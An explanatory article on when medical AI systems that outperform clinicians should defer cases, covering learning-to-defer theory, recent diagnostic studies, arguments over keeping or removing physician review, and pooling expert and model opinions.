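# Checking a medical AI that outperforms clinicians: expert opinion versus tests, pathology and outcomes

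## What deferral is, and what happens to it when the model beats the doctor

Medical artificial intelligence (AI) includes software that reads scans. More recently, it also includes large language models, the text-generating systems behind chatbots, which propose diagnoses from a patient's history and test results. A hospital that adopts such a system must decide how much to leave to it. One common proposal is for the model to decide the cases it handles well and defer the rest. Deferral means passing a case on instead of deciding it alone, and whoever or whatever receives the case is the deferral target.

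In most designs the model defers to a doctor, on the assumption that the doctor will do better on the cases the model finds hard. There was little reason to question this while diagnostic software performed poorly. In 2026, however, *Science* published two studies in which models diagnosed more accurately than individual physicians. If the doctor is now more likely than the model to get a hard case wrong, deferral adds errors, and the hospital has to send those cases elsewhere or stop checking cases one by one.

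A hospital can also send a case to a group of clinicians and pool their opinions, perhaps together with the answers of other models. It can use a model judge, an AI model that grades another model's output against stated criteria. It can order a test, or book a second appointment to see how the patient does. The remaining option is to stop checking individual cases, let the model's decisions stand, and have people monitor only the model's overall record.

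Some of these checks rest on opinion and others on what happens in the patient's body. Suppose a model reads the notes of a patient with a sore throat and diagnoses a bacterial infection. If a second doctor reads the same notes and disagrees, that is an opinion-anchored check, because it depends on a judgement about the case, by people or models. If the doctor swabs the throat and a laboratory grows streptococci from the swab, that is a reality-anchored check, because it depends on a new observation of the patient. Neither label is an established term, and the two mark the ends of a scale. A biopsy provides new tissue, but a pathologist still has to interpret it. A panel of doctors may judge a case using months of follow-up notes, so their opinion depends heavily on what actually happened.

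The distinction also matters for the design of the model. Much of the research on medical language models gives them two options, to answer or to abstain. Yang and Wu (2026), in *Decide, Ask, or Defer*, split abstention into asking for one more piece of evidence and handing the case to a clinician. They took 50 synthetic patients, revealed a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the evidence about each, and gave the resulting 200 snapshots to three models (versions of Qwen, Gemini and GPT). At least two of the models chose different actions in 137 of the 200, so what happens to a case currently depends partly on which model the hospital bought. The models still disagreed in 37 of the 50 snapshots that contained all the evidence, and Qwen requested more information in half of these 50, though there was none left to give.

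### The rule for deferring

Work on classifiers that may decline to answer goes back to the 1950s. The older approach, rejection learning, gives the model a fixed penalty each time it declines, so the model declines whenever its confidence falls below a set level. Madras, Pitassi and Zemel (2017), in *Predict Responsibly*, pointed out that a fixed penalty makes sense only if whoever receives the case is equally reliable on every case. Their example is a model that looks for melanoma and does badly on the non-pigmented kind. Rejection learning would send those cases to the doctor. But if the doctor is even worse at them, the model should answer despite its uncertainty. Where the doctor is especially good, the model should defer more readily than its own confidence suggests. They called this approach, which adapts to the doctor's reliability, learning to defer.

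Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, derived the best possible policy in exact form. Write x for everything the model receives about a case, Y for the true diagnosis, M for the expert's answer, and c(x) for the cost of asking, in units of one error. The model's best answer is the likeliest diagnosis given x, so its chance of error is one minus the probability of that diagnosis. To make the expected losses of the model and expert together as small as possible, the system should defer when

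P(M ≠ Y | x) + c(x) ≤ 1 − max P(Y = y | x),

with the maximum running over the possible diagnoses y. In words: defer when the expert's chance of error on this case, plus the cost of asking, is no greater than the model's chance of error.

Every probability in the formula is conditional on x, the information the model has. The expert may have more, since a doctor at the bedside can also see how ill the patient looks. Mozannar and Sontag explicitly allow for such side information, but it enters the rule only as an average over patients with the same x. If doctors do well on patients whose files look like this one, the system will defer this one. But it cannot pick out the particular patient whose pallor would have helped a doctor reach the right answer, because pallor is not in x.

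For example, suppose a model is right in 90% of cases and a clinician in 80%. In the tenth of cases that the model can recognise as unusual, it is right in 60% and the clinician in 85%. Over 1,000 patients, the model alone makes 100 mistakes, 40 of them in the 100 unusual cases, where the clinician would make 15. Referring those 100 patients to the clinician reduces the total to 75 mistakes, an accuracy of 92.5%, which is higher than either achieves alone. Consulting the clinician is therefore worthwhile despite their lower overall accuracy, provided that the burden of each referral is less than a quarter of the harm of a mistake.

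Now the developer releases a version that scores 88% on the unusual cases and performs as before on the rest. It makes 12 mistakes on the unusual cases, where the clinician would make 15. The system therefore keeps every case, and total mistakes drop to 72. The rule never sends this clinician another patient, even though the clinician is as accurate as before. The switch is also abrupt, so if deferring carries no penalty, a model that scored 84% on those cases would defer all of them, and one that scored 86% would defer none. The clinician might well have caught several of the new version's 12 mistakes. A method that combined the two answers could make use of that, but this rule only selects one of them.

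A better average alone therefore does not end deferral. With the model at 90% accuracy and the clinician at 80%, the hospital should still have deferred a tenth of its patients. Deferral ends when, after counting the cost of asking the clinician, the model does at least as well as the clinician on every kind of case it can tell apart. Checking this requires accuracy figures for both the model and the clinician on each kind of case.

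It is much less certain that a system can find the right tenth in practice than in theory. Most experiments have used simulated experts. *Learning to Defer with Guidance on Real World Medical Data* (Sun, Strong and Noble, 2026) used real radiologists' readings of 324 chest X-rays. The AI was right 92.0% of the time and the radiologists 91.9%, and each did better on different findings, which should make deferral useful. Yet ordinary learning to defer reached 92.0%, no better than the AI alone. Adding a third option, sending the case to a radiologist together with the AI's reading, raised accuracy to 97.5%, with 38% of cases going to a radiologist. The dataset is small, and the researchers pooled the readings into one composite expert because no radiologist had read all the images. On two larger datasets, ordinary deferral did beat both the AI and the radiologists, by about one and four points,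 but there the researchers had simulated the AI's performance.

The clinician's accuracy also varies over time. Mou, Wynn and Nalisnick (2026), in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, cite a 2020 mammography study of 197 radiologists by Alshabibi and colleagues, in which specificity, the share of healthy women the readers correctly cleared, fell from 82.7% in the early morning to 71.7% in the late morning. An eleven-point drop is more than enough to reverse the deferral decision in the worked example. Mou and colleagues therefore let the expert's error term vary with time, so the same X-ray might go to the radiologist at eight o'clock and stay with the model at noon.

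### How far ahead the models are

The larger of the two *Science* results concerns MAI-DxO, the Microsoft AI Diagnostic Orchestrator. *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, a preprint by Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025), describes the method. A single language model plays five members of a medical panel: one keeps a ranked list of diagnoses, one picks tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches the cost and one checks the others' work. The panel starts from two or three sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. The physicians in the comparison worked through cases in the same way.

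The hard cases come from the *New England Journal of Medicine* (NEJM), which publishes difficult cases with their final diagnosis. That diagnosis was the reference standard, the answer a study treats as correct when it scores a doctor or a model. A model judge compared each answer with it, using a five-point rubric that physicians had written, and passed answers close enough that treatment would stay largely the same. Nori and colleagues had physicians regrade 56 of the system's answers and 56 of the doctors'. The physicians agreed well with the model judge (a kappa of 0.70 and 0.87, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and in four of the five disagreements they thought the judge was too strict.

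In this exercise, another model, the gatekeeper, holds the case file and releases findings only on request. When someone orders a test that the published case never mentions, the gatekeeper generates a fictional but plausible result. The designers first tried answering "not available", but that tipped players off that they were on the wrong track. Physicians who reviewed 508 of the gatekeeper's replies flagged only eight, so the fictional results seem to have been sound. Still, a test result in this simulation may be a language model's guess rather than an observation of a patient.

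In the version that *Science* published in October 2026, MAI-DxO running on OpenAI's GPT-5 correctly diagnosed 83.2% of 304 NEJM cases, compared with 36.1% for generalist physicians who had access to reference materials. The physicians' figure comes from the 56 most recent cases, which the developers had held out, according to the Turkish newspaper report *Yapay zeka doktorları geride bıraktı! Teşhis testinde yüzde 83 başarı* in Türkiye Gazetesi. On 325 more typical emergency cases, MAI-DxO scored 80.3% and physicians scored 46.8%.

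The reference standard for those emergency cases is less reliable. The cases are hospital records of patients admitted from the emergency department, and the diagnosis on file counts as the correct answer. According to Libnanews' *Medical Diagnosis*, clinicians reviewed 71 of the records and corrected the reference diagnosis in 13 (18%). Such errors lower the scores of both sides and are very unlikely to explain a gap of 33 points, but they make it hard to tell how many of the model's remaining failures are real mistakes.

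A more serious limit is that the model was compared with generalists working alone from text. Specialists or teams normally handle cases as hard as the NEJM ones, and neither took part, according to UA.News' *Microsoft AI diagnosed 83% of complex cases in simulation*. The result is strong evidence about those generalists, but it does not settle who should make the final decision when the model would defer to a specialist or a team.

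The other study used an older model in conditions closer to ordinary practice. In *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks of a physician*, Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) tested OpenAI's o1 on 76 randomly selected emergency department patients at Beth Israel Deaconess, a Boston teaching hospital. The model and two attending physicians (fully qualified senior doctors) received the same text from the record at three stages of care, and each listed up to five possible diagnoses at each stage. At triage, when a nurse first sorts patients by urgency, o1's list contained the right diagnosis or one very close to it in 67.1% of cases, against 55.3% and 50.0% for the physicians. After the emergency doctor's examination, o1 scored 72.4%, against 61.8% and 52.6%. On admission to a ward or intensive care, it scored 81.6%, against 78.9% and 69.7%. The model's lead over the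 better physician shrank from about 12 percentage points to under 3 as examination findings and test results came in.

According to the preprint of the same study, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* by Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2024), two other attending physicians read each patient's whole record, including follow-up visits, and settled on a final diagnosis. They then graded the lists without knowing whose they were. The blinding worked, as one answered "can't tell" for 84% of the lists and the other for 94%. They gave the same score, on a scale from zero to five, only 54% of the time and settled the rest by discussion. So the final diagnosis rests on later events, but whether an answer came close enough to it is the physicians' opinion.

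Besides the emergency cases, Brodeur and colleagues ran five experiments on written cases with o1-preview, an early release of the model. The experiments differed a good deal in what counted as right.

| Cases | Source of the right answer | Model | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|
| 76 emergency patients, at triage | Final diagnosis from the full later record | 67.1% | 55.3% and 50.0% |
| 143 NEJM cases | Published final diagnosis | 78.3% had it in the list | Lower, on a subset of 101 cases |
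| 20 teaching cases | Graders' view of the written reasoning | 78 of 80 perfect scores | 28 of 80 for attending physicians |
| 5 treatment-planning cases | Rubric from 25 experts | Median 89% | Median 34% |
| 6 older diagnostic cases | Rubric covering both diagnosis and reasoning | Median 97% | Median 74%, difference not statistically significant |
| 5 probability exercises | Expert panel's estimates from the literature | About the same as the older GPT-4 | Much wider spread of estimates |

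Only the first two rows score the model against a known final diagnosis, and even there physicians judged whether the answers matched. The remaining rows measure agreement with what experts consider good reasoning, good management or a sensible estimate. Two of those rows have the widest gaps in the study. Because the tasks differ as well as the scoring, the wider gaps don't prove that expert rubrics make the model look better than it is. But the model's lead of twelve to seventeen points at triage is a better guide to how often it finds what is wrong with the patient than its lead of fifty-five points in treatment planning.

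In the study's teaching cases, graders also counted "cannot-miss" diagnoses, the dangerous ones that a doctor must consider early. The model included a median of 92% of them, which was not significantly better than the physicians. This matters for the deferral rule because the model did better on average, but the study did not show that it was better at avoiding the most damaging errors. The model chose the right next test in 87.5% of 136 NEJM cases, though Fortune (2026) reported Brodeur's warning that AI tends to suggest unnecessary tests, which can do more harm than good. When a case is deferred to a test, c(x) should include that harm.

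The models being compared with clinicians keep changing. According to Inc. Russia, MAI-DxO running on GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released in April 2026, scored almost 87% on the NEJM cases and about 85% on the emergency cases. But GPT-5.5 used on its own with a short prompt scored 72% on the NEJM cases, below the older GPT-5's 78.9%. An upgrade can move a model ahead of clinicians on one kind of case, or in one configuration, and behind them on another. A hospital would have to work out its deferral policy again after each release.

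### Correcting, measuring and training

So far the check has had one purpose, which is to correct a wrong decision before it reaches the patient. This is case-level oversight, which the clinician in the worked example could no longer provide. A check also measures how often the model is right and on which patients, and it supplies the answers developers use to train the next version. These purposes make different demands, so a target that fails at one may do well at another.

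Correction has the tightest deadline, because the verdict must arrive before the patient is treated. It must also be more accurate than the model's for that patient. Measurement can be done later and doesn't need to cover every case. It informs system-level oversight, which means judging whether the model should be in use at all. Brodeur and colleagues call for monitoring at this level, covering safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy.

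Measuring a model's accuracy requires a reference standard better than the model, and the problems with using a weaker one are easy to overlook. Suppose a hospital grades a model on yes-or-no diagnoses by its agreement with a clinician who is right 80% of the time, and the two make their mistakes independently. A model that is right 90% of the time will agree with the clinician in 74% of cases. At 95% accuracy, agreement rises to 77%. A perfect model would score 80%, while a model that copied the clinician, mistakes included, would score 100%. Past a certain point, the score mostly measures how closely the model resembles the clinician. Examinations with reliable answer keys have a different limit. Fortune reported that models now score close to 100% on the multiple-choice tests researchers once used to compare them, so those tests can no longer show progress.

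The same arithmetic applies to training. Developers who reward a model for matching clinicians' answers push it towards the copy and away from the perfect model. Learning when to defer also requires true answers. For each past case, Mozannar and Sontag's method needs the file, the expert's answer and the correct diagnosis. The expert's answer can't also serve as the correct diagnosis, so someone has to find out independently what the patient had.

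Mou and colleagues observe that a deployed system collects evidence of whether the expert was right only on the cases it deferred, and only if someone verifies them later. If deferral collapses and the system keeps every case, it gets no new evidence about the clinician. The clinician may improve, or a new strain or scanner may make the model worse for some group of patients, but the system will keep every case based on old figures unless the hospital has another way to detect the change.

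A clinician whose corrections no longer improve the model's decisions on average might still help measure its accuracy, if he has access to something better than his own first impression. A biopsy might correct the decision in a particular case and also show the developer whether the model was right. Five-year survival is known too late to correct the decision, but it may be the best measure available. Once the model is the better diagnostician, we need to ask of each source it might defer to whether that source can still correct a decision in time, measure a model more accurate than its examiners, or provide the answers for training the next model.

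## Keep the clinician as the check, or remove the check

The simplest response to a model that diagnoses better than physicians is to keep physicians in charge of it anyway. The main professional bodies in the United States recommend this. In June 2026 the American Medical Association (AMA) adopted policies stating that AI should assist but never decide by itself, and that physicians should oversee it wherever it plays a part in patient care. The American College of Physicians (ACP), which represents specialists in internal medicine, had already recommended that AI should not replace physicians' decision-making (ACP 2024), and it maintained this position in a new ethics paper (ACP 2026). Four authors took the opposite view in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, arguing that once a model is consistently better than physicians, having physicians correct it makes care worse.

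### What a physician adds

The professional bodies' position can hold even if the AI is the better diagnostician, because a physician in the room has information that nobody types into the record. For example, a patient may insist that he takes his tablets while his wife shakes her head. The deferral rule does not account for such details, but the physician can act on them.

The value of a clinician's check depends on how the model gets its information. In both *Science* studies, the models worked from case files that people had already prepared. An anonymous commenter on a post about the debate by the oncologist Vinay Prasad argues that a study case is complete and true because an expert has assembled and checked it, so a physician who reviews the model's answer has no false facts to correct. In a real clinic, the commenter argues, the physician may be the only one trying to establish the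 facts.

But a model that interviews patients can collect some of the missing information itself. Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026), in *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, tested AMIE, Google's system for taking a medical history by text chat, at a primary care clinic in Boston. A hundred patients completed a chat with AMIE up to five days before an urgent appointment, while a physician watched over a video link. AMIE could not examine anyone, but its chats revealed that two other patients' charts listed the wrong complaint. One wanted to discuss a pregnancy and the other a mental health problem, so both had to leave the study partway through the chat.

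The patient's values also matter, mainly for treatment rather than diagnosis. For example, whether a frail patient with pneumonia should go into hospital depends on what the patient wants. Under the AMA's framework *The Physician's Role in the Digital and AI Era of Medicine*, published in August 2026, physicians remain responsible for balancing competing risks and for decisions that fit each patient's circumstances, preferences and goals. John Whyte, the AMA's chief executive, made the same distinction between diagnosis and care in Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI*, saying he did not think performing a diagnostic test was the practice of medicine.

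Some evidence suggests that physicians keep an advantage in managing patients after they have lost it in diagnosis. In the Boston clinic, panels of three physicians compared AMIE's diagnoses and plans with those of the treating clinicians, without knowing whose were whose. They found no significant difference in the quality of the diagnoses or in the appropriateness and safety of the plans, but they rated the clinicians' plans as significantly more practical and more cost-effective. In the earlier treatment-planning experiment, by contrast, o1-preview far outscored physicians on an expert rubric. A plan for a written case can score well for thoroughness without anyone checking whether the patient can get to the appointments. However, the comparison in Boston was unequal, because the clinicians had met the patients and had received AMIE's chat transcript.

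*Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) points out that rules around the world require a licensed professional to remain accountable for individual diagnoses and treatment plans. Nobody has settled who would be liable if an AI made a mistake alone. These are strong practical reasons for a hospital to keep a physician's name on each case, but they don't show whether the physician's review makes the decision more accurate.

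According to ICT&health's *ACP sets ethical guideposts for AI in medical practice* (2026), the ACP wants physicians to keep the skills to judge whether a model's recommendation makes sense, and warns that dependence on AI could erode those skills. The *JAMA* paper cites the same erosion as a reason to expect less and less from physician review.

### Review after the conversation

If a physician has to sit through every consultation, the model saves little time. Vedadi and colleagues, most of them at Google, designed a less time-consuming arrangement called asynchronous oversight, in which the AI talks to the patient first and a physician reviews the result later. Their system, g-AMIE, is a version of AMIE that is not allowed to give individual medical advice.

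g-AMIE begins the consultation by asking the patient, by text, about symptoms, past illnesses, medication and family history. Once it has enough information for a provisional list of diagnoses, it asks questions to distinguish between them. It then summarises what it has understood, invites corrections, and tells the patient that a physician will look at the conversation. A second AI agent screens each reply before the patient sees it and rewrites anything that amounts to a diagnosis or a recommendation. A third agent turns the conversation into a clinical note, with a proposed diagnosis and plan, and drafts a message to the patient.

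The physician opens all this on one screen, with the transcript beside the editable note and draft message. The physician then either authorises the message or asks for a follow-up consultation with the patient. The patient receives no advice until then.

To test the arrangement, Vedadi and colleagues hired actors to play patients in 60 scripted scenarios. Each scenario went to g-AMIE, to a primary care physician with a few years' experience, and to a nurse practitioner or physician assistant, all barred from giving advice. Twenty physicians with more experience reviewed the work without knowing whether a person or the AI had taken the history. Nineteen other primary care physicians, who were given each scenario's true diagnosis, graded the results. AI graders also scored the diagnoses against the true one.

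The AI graders judged g-AMIE's leading diagnosis correct in 81.7% of scenarios, compared with 53.3% for the junior physicians and 63.3% for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants. g-AMIE also covered more of the warning signs examiners had listed for each scenario (64.2%, against 40.0% and 51.7% for the two human groups, respectively). The reviewers accepted its message to the patient, with or without edits, in 93.3% of scenarios. Reviewing a case took about 60% as long as a full text consultation took physicians in an earlier study.

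Graders judged that the reviewers' edits improved g-AMIE's diagnoses in only 4 of the 60 scenarios and made them worse in 13. The same reviewers improved diagnoses more often when the original work was weaker, in 12 scenarios for the junior physicians and 10 for the nurse practitioners and physician assistants.

There are reasons not to read too much into the 13. The reviewers often shortened g-AMIE's long notes and cut its justifications, which graders may have marked down even where the edits would not have harmed the patient. Some reviewers were also writing for billing or for the next doctor. The reviewers did consistently correct notes that included something the patient had never said. They could check those errors against the transcript, but they had only their own judgement when correcting a diagnosis.

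The arrangement also gives up much of what the AMA and the ACP value in a physician. The reviewer reads the words that g-AMIE elicited without seeing the patient, and so can't notice that the patient is pale or that his wife is shaking her head. Reviewers complained in interviews that they had too few ways to contact the patient directly. Asking for a follow-up consultation recovers the bedside information, but each one uses some of the time saved. Without a follow-up, the review is mostly a second opinion on the same text, with a licensed person accountable for it.

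### The argument for removing the check

In *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, Emanuel, Baker-Butler, Khosla and Khosla (2026) think that this second opinion will soon do more harm than good. They say generative AI already equals or outperforms physicians at five cognitive tasks: getting the relevant information from a patient, listing the possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing guideline-recommended treatment, and managing chronic disease. They expect AI to be ready to work alone on such tasks in "some, maybe many" clinical workflows by 2030. Neal Khosla runs Curai Health, a virtual clinic company, and Vinod Khosla has invested in it and in OpenAI.

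Most of the studies supporting the claim directly compare a model with physicians. The figures below come from Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) and epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026).

| Study | AI | Physicians | What the score measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AMIE, 159 simulated consultations | 97% favourable for drawing out the complaint | 50% | Physicians' ratings |
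| OpenAI's o3, 377 complex cases | Right diagnosis ranked first in 60% | 15.9%, on 302 of the cases | Match with the final diagnosis |
| MAI-DxO, 56 difficult cases | Right about four times as often, at 19.1% lower cost | Worked without colleagues or reference materials | Match with the published diagnosis |
| GPT-4, written cases | Median 92% | 76% with GPT-4's help | Physicians' scoring of the reasoning |
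| Voice-based AI adjusting insulin, randomised trial | Best dose in a median of 15 days | More than 56 days | Time until real patients reached the dose |

Only the insulin trial followed patients, and adjusting a dose towards a measurable target is a narrow task. In two of the other rows, physicians judged the AI's performance, so part of the case for removing the clinician's check still depends on physicians' judgement.

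A model that easily beats physicians could still benefit from having one review its answers. To argue that review does harm, Emanuel and colleagues rely on a 2024 meta-analysis of 106 experiments in which people and AI worked together, at least 20 of them in medicine. Combining the two improved results where people alone did better than the AI, but gave significantly worse results than the AI alone where the AI did better. A 2025 review of 52 clinical studies found that teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. Emanuel and colleagues make an exception for radiology, where AI alone has not reliably beaten physicians and where breast screening programmes already use arbitration to settle disagreements between readers.

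A little arithmetic shows why review can turn harmful as models improve. Suppose a model is right in a share *a* of cases. A reviewer corrects a share *r* of its mistakes and spoils a share *s* of its right answers. Review raises accuracy only if

r(1 − a) > s·a.

Suppose a reviewer corrects 30% of a model's mistakes and wrongly overrules 2% of its right answers. If the model is right 90% of the time, then among 1,000 patients the reviewer corrects 30 of its 100 mistakes and overrules 18 of its 900 right answers, which raises accuracy to 91.2%. If the model is right 95% of the time, the same reviewer corrects 15 mistakes and overrules 19 right answers, which lowers accuracy to 94.6%, because there are fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to overrule. The reviewer lowers accuracy whenever the model is right more than 93.75% of the time. In an interview with Southwick (2026), published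 as *Ezekiel Emanuel*, Emanuel gave the example of a model that is right 99.9% of the time. For every 1,000 patients, this reviewer would correct an average of 0.3 of that model's mistakes and overrule about 20 of its right answers.

The inequality depends on how well the reviewer can tell the model's mistakes from its right answers. It does not include his own diagnostic accuracy, so "better than humans alone" is only a rough guide to whether he should stay. A reviewer who diagnoses badly on his own but overrules the model only when he finds a plain factual error might have an *s* close to zero, and would then remain useful for a very long time. The inequality also treats all mistakes as equally serious. If the 15 corrections include a missed heart attack and most of the 19 spoiled answers lead only to an unnecessary blood test, the hospital should keep the reviewer and accept the lower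 accuracy.

Emanuel and colleagues give two reasons to expect reviewers to do this poorly. One is algorithm aversion, the tendency to override a computer's advice even after learning that it is more accurate than one's own judgement. This would push *s* up. It appeared in about 75% of the studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. The other is deskilling, which would push *r* down. Endoscopists exposed to AI-assisted colonoscopy have already shown signs of it. Even Prasad, who sees little value in arguing over forecasts, finds it entirely possible that doctors will override AI and worsen outcomes.

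### Two experiments on working together

The 76% for physicians using GPT-4 is the most striking figure in the case against review, because those physicians had the better answer available and did not use it. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, Everett, Bunning and colleagues asked whether the problem was how the physicians and the model worked together. They used the same written cases and scoring scheme, but replaced the ordinary chatbot with a version of GPT-4 that they had instructed to collaborate. The physician and the model each analysed the case, then the system set out where they agreed and disagreed, criticised each diagnosis, and invited discussion.

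Seventy physicians each worked through up to six cases in an hour. They were randomly assigned to see the AI's analysis either before or after giving their own. Physicians with ordinary resources such as search engines and medical reference sites scored 75%. Those who consulted the AI afterwards scored 82%, and those who saw it first scored 85%. The AI alone had a headline score of 90%, which was a rounded median, and averaged 87% in the statistical comparison. Its lead over the assisted physicians was not statistically significant.

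So physicians don't necessarily lower a model's performance as much as the earlier study suggested. The better workflow may not be the only reason, since only 8% of these physicians had never used generative AI, compared with 32% in the earlier study. The trial also gives little support to the view that physicians improve on the model. The AI alone still had the highest score, and a trial of this size could easily miss a real gap of a few points in either direction. If the AI does equally well with or without a physician, the physician spent ten or eleven minutes on each case without adding anything the graders could detect.

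Everett and colleagues also found that the physicians' answers influenced the model's. In a sample of cases where the model received the physician's answers first, its list included all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time, although it had instructions to disregard them. When the model went first, the figure was 3%. A hospital that wants a physician and a model to check each other should therefore get the model's diagnoses before giving it the physician's.

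In the trial, every physician worked with the AI on every case. The usual assumption about deferral is that clinicians perform the same on the cases they receive as they would have without the model. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested that assumption on 259 clinicians from nine US states. The clinicians treated written cases of acute respiratory failure, in which a patient may have pneumonia, heart failure, chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, any combination of these, or none. They decided whether to give the standard treatment for each condition.

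Each clinician did three cases unaided and then six with a model. About half of them saw all the model's predictions. The others saw a version that withheld the wrong predictions and displayed a message saying that the model deferred to the clinician. The researchers could withhold the wrong predictions because they knew the true diagnoses. They also withheld a few correct ones to make the setup more realistic. The results below cover the medical conditions that the model got wrong and the few for which the researchers withheld a correct prediction.

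| | Unaided | Prediction shown | Told that the model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatment not given | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatment given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

The middle column shows how well clinicians catch a model's mistakes. With the full case in front of them, they made the right choice half the time, which is what chance would give on a yes-or-no decision. This supports Emanuel and colleagues, though the cases were difficult and the clinicians did only somewhat better unaided.

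The last column shows a problem with deferral. Hiding the wrong predictions stopped the extra unneeded treatment, but clinicians still withheld needed treatment more often than when they worked without AI. Although the clinicians had confirmed beforehand that they understood a deferral to mean the model was giving no opinion, Jabbour and colleagues suggest that some took it as a sign that the condition was absent, or that the predictions still on the screen drew their attention to other diagnoses. Missed treatment rose by only 2 percentage points among clinicians who had used decision-support software before, compared with 13 among the rest, so experience with such software may prevent much of this. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, and the study was too small to compare such subgroups formally.

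*OmniMed-Jev* (Tang and Chen, 2026) interprets the work of Jabbour and colleagues as showing that deferral relocates error rather than removing it. That is a little too strong, because 55% is still better than 50%. The result matters more for the deferral rule, because developers usually estimate the clinician's chance of error from clinicians working unaided. In the earlier worked example, the clinician was right in 85% of the unusual cases. If deferring lowered that by seven points, as it did here (a drop that was not statistically significant), the true figure would be 78%. The rule would still hand those cases to the clinician if the model were right in 80% of them, even though the model would be more accurate.

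### What would count as harm

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji raises a different objection to the *JAMA* argument. Hospitals have spent decades measuring quality of care by its processes, such as whether a doctor ordered the recommended test, because processes are easy to measure. Some turned out to have little to do with how patients fared. Taking a history, listing diagnoses and following guidelines are processes too, so a model may do all of them better without making anyone healthier. Ranji cites a trial in Kenyan primary care in which AI improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on treatment failure.

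Ranji's objection applies equally to physician review. If a high score on a rubric doesn't prove that an AI gives better care, then the 13 diagnoses that reviewers made worse in Vedadi and colleagues' study, where the patients were actors, don't prove that review harms patients. The objection doesn't settle which side is right, because that depends on evidence that neither side has much of.

Emanuel agrees that the evidence is thin. He told Southwick that few of the studies took place in real clinical settings, and he blamed this on the lack of rules covering regulation, liability and payment. He also said nobody knows how often physicians misdiagnose, which makes it hard to say what error rate an autonomous AI would have to beat.

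If a hospital follows Emanuel's advice and no clinician reviews the cases, it is unclear what he and his colleagues would accept as proof that patients were being harmed. A physician's objection to a particular decision would not be enough, since they argue that the physician is more likely than the model to be wrong. They could hardly dismiss physicians' grading altogether, because much of their own evidence consists of it. If blinded physicians' ratings count when they favour the AI, poor ratings on a random sample of its cases should count against it. But if the model is better than the graders, some of those poor ratings will be the graders' mistakes.

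Following patients up avoids only part of this difficulty, as the Boston study shows. AMIE's list contained the final diagnosis for 88 of the 98 patients who kept their appointments, and put it first for 55 of them (56%). Three internists who had not seen AMIE's output determined the final diagnosis from the patient's chart eight weeks after the visit. For 52 patients, no diagnostic test had confirmed it. It was often the treating clinician's conclusion, and that clinician had been sent AMIE's list before the appointment. AMIE's accuracy tended to be higher in this group. These patients may have had more straightforward complaints, or some clinicians may have followed AMIE's suggestion, which was then counted as correct, but the study cannot separate these explanations.

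The study also can't show what would have happened without the clinicians, because every patient went on to see one. If AMIE had missed something, the clinician could have found it at the appointment and ordered the test that would prove AMIE wrong. Without the clinician, that test wouldn't happen unless someone arranged it another way. A patient whose cancer the model missed would go home reassured, and the hospital's records would show no problem with the consultation.

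A randomised comparison would be the most convincing evidence. Some patients would get AI alone and others a physician with AI, and researchers who did not know the assignments would count late diagnoses, emergency admissions and deaths in both groups. Emanuel would presumably accept a worse result for AI alone as proof of harm, since he calls for real-world studies. He has also argued, with Alon Bergman and Robert Wachter, for licensing autonomous AI much as states license doctors, according to Axios' *Future of Health Care*. The licensor would need to decide in advance what evidence would justify revoking a licence, and ensure that someone still collected it once physicians no longer checked the AI's work.

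## Pooled opinion: expert panels, mixed groups and model judges

A physician who reviews a model's answer has to decide whether to believe it, and physicians often decide wrongly. Pooling removes that decision by having several judges (clinicians, models or both) each give an opinion without seeing the others', then combining the opinions into one verdict with a fixed rule such as a majority vote.

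A group can be right more often than any of its members. Suppose five clinicians each get a yes-or-no diagnosis right 80% of the time and make their mistakes independently. The majority is wrong only when at least three of them are wrong about the same patient, so it is right 94% of the time. The group would be more accurate than a model that is right 90% of the time, even though each clinician alone would be less accurate than the model.

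### Adding a weaker judge to a stronger model

A weaker judge can also improve on a model without outvoting it. Suppose the model puts the probability of a disease at 70%, and a clinician who has not seen the model's answer says the patient doesn't have it. This clinician recognises 80% of the patients who have the disease (a sensitivity of 80%) and clears 80% of those who don't (a specificity of 80%). She says no to 20% of ill patients and 80% of healthy ones, so under Bayes' rule her "no" divides the odds of disease by four:

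(70 / 30) × (20 / 80) = 7 / 12,

which is a probability of about 37%. The disease was likelier than not, and now it isn't.

If the model's initial probability had been 97%, the same "no" would have lowered it only to about 89%. A second independent clinician who also said no would lower it to 67%, and a third would lower it to below half. A clinician's opinion therefore changes the probability most when the model is unsure. Even the drop to 89% can matter, because 89% may be too low to start chemotherapy without a biopsy.

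Combining the model's answer with the clinician's, which Mozannar and Sontag's deferral rule doesn't do, requires the model's probabilities to be accurate, so that about 70 of every 100 patients it rates at 70% have the disease. The clinician's mistakes must also be independent of the model's.

Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond AI advice*, tested a simpler rule that needs no probabilities, which they call the hybrid confirmation tree. A person and the model each judge the case alone. If they agree, their answer stands. If they disagree, a second person, also working unaided, breaks the tie. When people are right in a share *h* of cases, the model in a share *a*, and all the errors are independent, the tree is right in a share

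h² + 2h(1 − h)a.

Adding two clinicians who are each 80% accurate would raise a model's accuracy from 90% to 92.8%, but would lower it from 97% to 95.0%. The break-even point is about 94%, where the odds that the model is right are 16 to 1. Those are also the combined odds for two agreeing clinicians at 4 to 1 each.

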